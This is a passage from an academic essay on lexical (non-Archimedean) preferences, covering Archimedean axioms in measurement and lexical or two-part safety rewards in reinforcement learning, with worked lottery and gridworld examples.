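Evidence against lexical priority is easier to obtain. If the official even once turns down a real chance of saving a life to keep $100, she doesn't rank lives strictly above money, unless she made a mistake or treated the chance as zero. Experimenters can check for both. Finite evidence can also count against both Hausner's lists and real-valued utility. People's choices in Allais's gambles do so because they often violate independence, which both theories require.

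We could also ask the official for her rule. A finite rule such as "Compare lives first, and look at the budget only to break a tie" covers infinitely many cases. If she programmed a computer to choose for her, we could read the rule in its code. But people often state strict rules and then break them, as many did with the engineered wheat. We can learn from the rule what she endorses, but her choices can confirm only that she has followed it so far.

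### The status of Archimedean axioms

The same difficulty affects measurement in general. Narens (1974) observes in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms* that Archimedean axioms differ in form from the other axioms of measurement and that nobody can verify them by experiment, except in trivial cases.

One axiom about length, for example, is that if rod A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Three rods could refute it. The Archimedean axiom is that enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will be longer than any given rod. If a million copies fall short, two million might be enough, so a test can confirm this axiom in a particular case but can't refute it, as with the monkeys' gambles.

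Narens shows that we can measure without the Archimedean axiom if we let measurements take values in a generalisation of the real numbers. He also shows that in all the interesting cases the axiom doesn't follow from the others, so accepting it is a further assumption. In *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms*, Mundy (1987) similarly derives the basic properties of scales for physical quantities without using the axiom, and concludes that physics gives no reason to assume it.

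If we have only finitely many things to measure, we don't need the axiom for real numbers either. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave conditions under which an additive scale of real numbers fits a finite set of comparisons. His conditions don't involve endless series, and we can check them with finitely many observations.

If real-valued utility can fit any finite record of choices that Hausner's lists can fit, economists have a good reason to use it by default, because one number is simpler than a list. But that doesn't show that people's values are finite, because a real-valued curve would also fit the recorded choices of someone who would never trade a life for money at any odds.

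Asking how large a value must be is more useful than asking whether it is infinite. If someone sincerely refuses the offer with a billion pills, that sets a very high minimum for the value they place on a life, but it doesn't show that the value is infinite. Further offers could raise that minimum or reveal a maximum.

### Rewards for machines

In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the numbers, so there is less need to infer them from behaviour. Much of the field relies on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this is true exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, including continuity, and a fifth about time.

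Without the fifth axiom, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. With it, each reward can be calculated from the latest step alone. The axiom requires that if putting the same event before two different futures shrinks the difference in their value, it must shrink it by the same factor whichever two futures we choose. Suppose a robot should serve tea after coffee and coffee after tea. Which drink is better to serve next then depends on the previous one, which violates the axiom. The designer can get around this by letting the reward depend on the previous drink as well.

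The continuity axiom matters when a goal has several parts. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer can say how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, a single reward may be enough. But if she wants safety to come strictly first, continuity fails and no single reward expresses her goal in every possible situation.

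Shakerinava and colleagues show that a reward needs exactly two parts if one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it is worse than any gamble without it, and the other outcomes satisfy continuity among themselves. Each of the other outcomes then gets the value (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the bad outcome gets (−1, 0). *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a related result directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

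In one of Shakerinava and colleagues' examples, a lottery leads to disaster with probability 1/3, to outcome x with probability 1/2 and to outcome y with probability 1/6. The chance of safety is therefore 2/3, and if all goes well, the chances of x and y are 3/4 and 1/4. Suppose that x is worth 8 and y is worth 4. The lottery's value is

1/3 × (−1, 0) + 1/2 × (0, 8) + 1/6 × (0, 4) ≈ (−0.333, 4.67).

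A lottery with a 33 per cent chance of disaster and a 67 per cent chance of a safe outcome worth nothing has a value of (−0.33, 0). The agent prefers it because its risk of disaster is a third of a percentage point lower.

The same idea works for a series of steps, but earlier rewards count only if the machine stays safe afterwards. Suppose a robot earns 5 points and then faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster, with another 10 points if it survives. Ordinary addition gives 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 points. In the two-part system, without discounting, the second entry is 0.9 × (5 + 10) = 13.5, because a disaster also cancels the first 5 points.

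Shakerinava and colleagues also illustrate this with a small map on which a robot makes four moves. Each time it leaves a green, red or blue position, it has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. From the green position, the best policy is to go left because that is safer, even though the larger rewards are on the right. From the red position, both directions are equally safe, so the robot goes right for the larger rewards.

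A single number would be enough for this map. Suppose each move earns between 0 and 10 points, so that four moves earn at most 40. A robot that leaves k dangerous positions stays safe with probability 0.9ᵏ. If two routes differ in safety, they differ by at least

0.9³ − 0.9⁴ = 0.0729.

Suppose we count points only when the robot finishes safely and subtract 550 for a disaster. The smallest difference in safety is then worth at least 550 × 0.0729 ≈ 40.1 points, which is more than any route can earn, so the penalty works the same way as the official's weight of 101. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. They also say that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

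A more common approach is to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some limit. This resembles the threshold view, on which a woman accepts a risk of death only if it is below one in a million. Bowling and colleagues show that this approach violates independence as well as continuity. In their example, a machine should earn as much profit as possible while keeping its average safety score at or above 0. Each result is written here as (profit, safety), though the example itself doesn't use those labels. The machine may take an even chance of (1, −1) and (0, 1), which averages (0.5, 0), but it may not take (1, −1) for certain. If each option is mixed equally with (0, 1), the first averages (0.25, 0.5) and the second averages (0.5, 0). Both are now allowed and the second earns more, so the machine's preference between the two options has reversed.

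Under such a limit, the best policy may involve choosing at random and may depend on where the machine starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexical goal, like an ordinary reward, avoids both complications, but their proof assumes that every entry in the list is discounted over time. The two-part safety reward doesn't discount disaster, so the result as stated doesn't cover that reward when a task can go on forever.

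Alexander and Pedersen also use an endless task to argue that real numbers may be inadequate for measuring a machine's intelligence. An agent lives forever in the Garden of Eden and gets a total reward of 1 if it never takes a forbidden action, and 0 if it ever does. One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 0.0001 per cent on each turn, and another with probability 99.999 per cent. Over an eternity, each has zero probability of never taking it, so both have an expected reward of zero, although the first behaves far better.

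Alexander and Pedersen choose a technical convention that turns this into a tie on a well-known measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. With hyperreals, both agents get an infinitely small positive score, and the first agent's is higher. But real numbers are enough to distinguish the agents after any finite number of turns. After a million turns, the first has about a 37 per cent chance of never having taken the forbidden action, while the second's chance is one in 10 to the power of five million.
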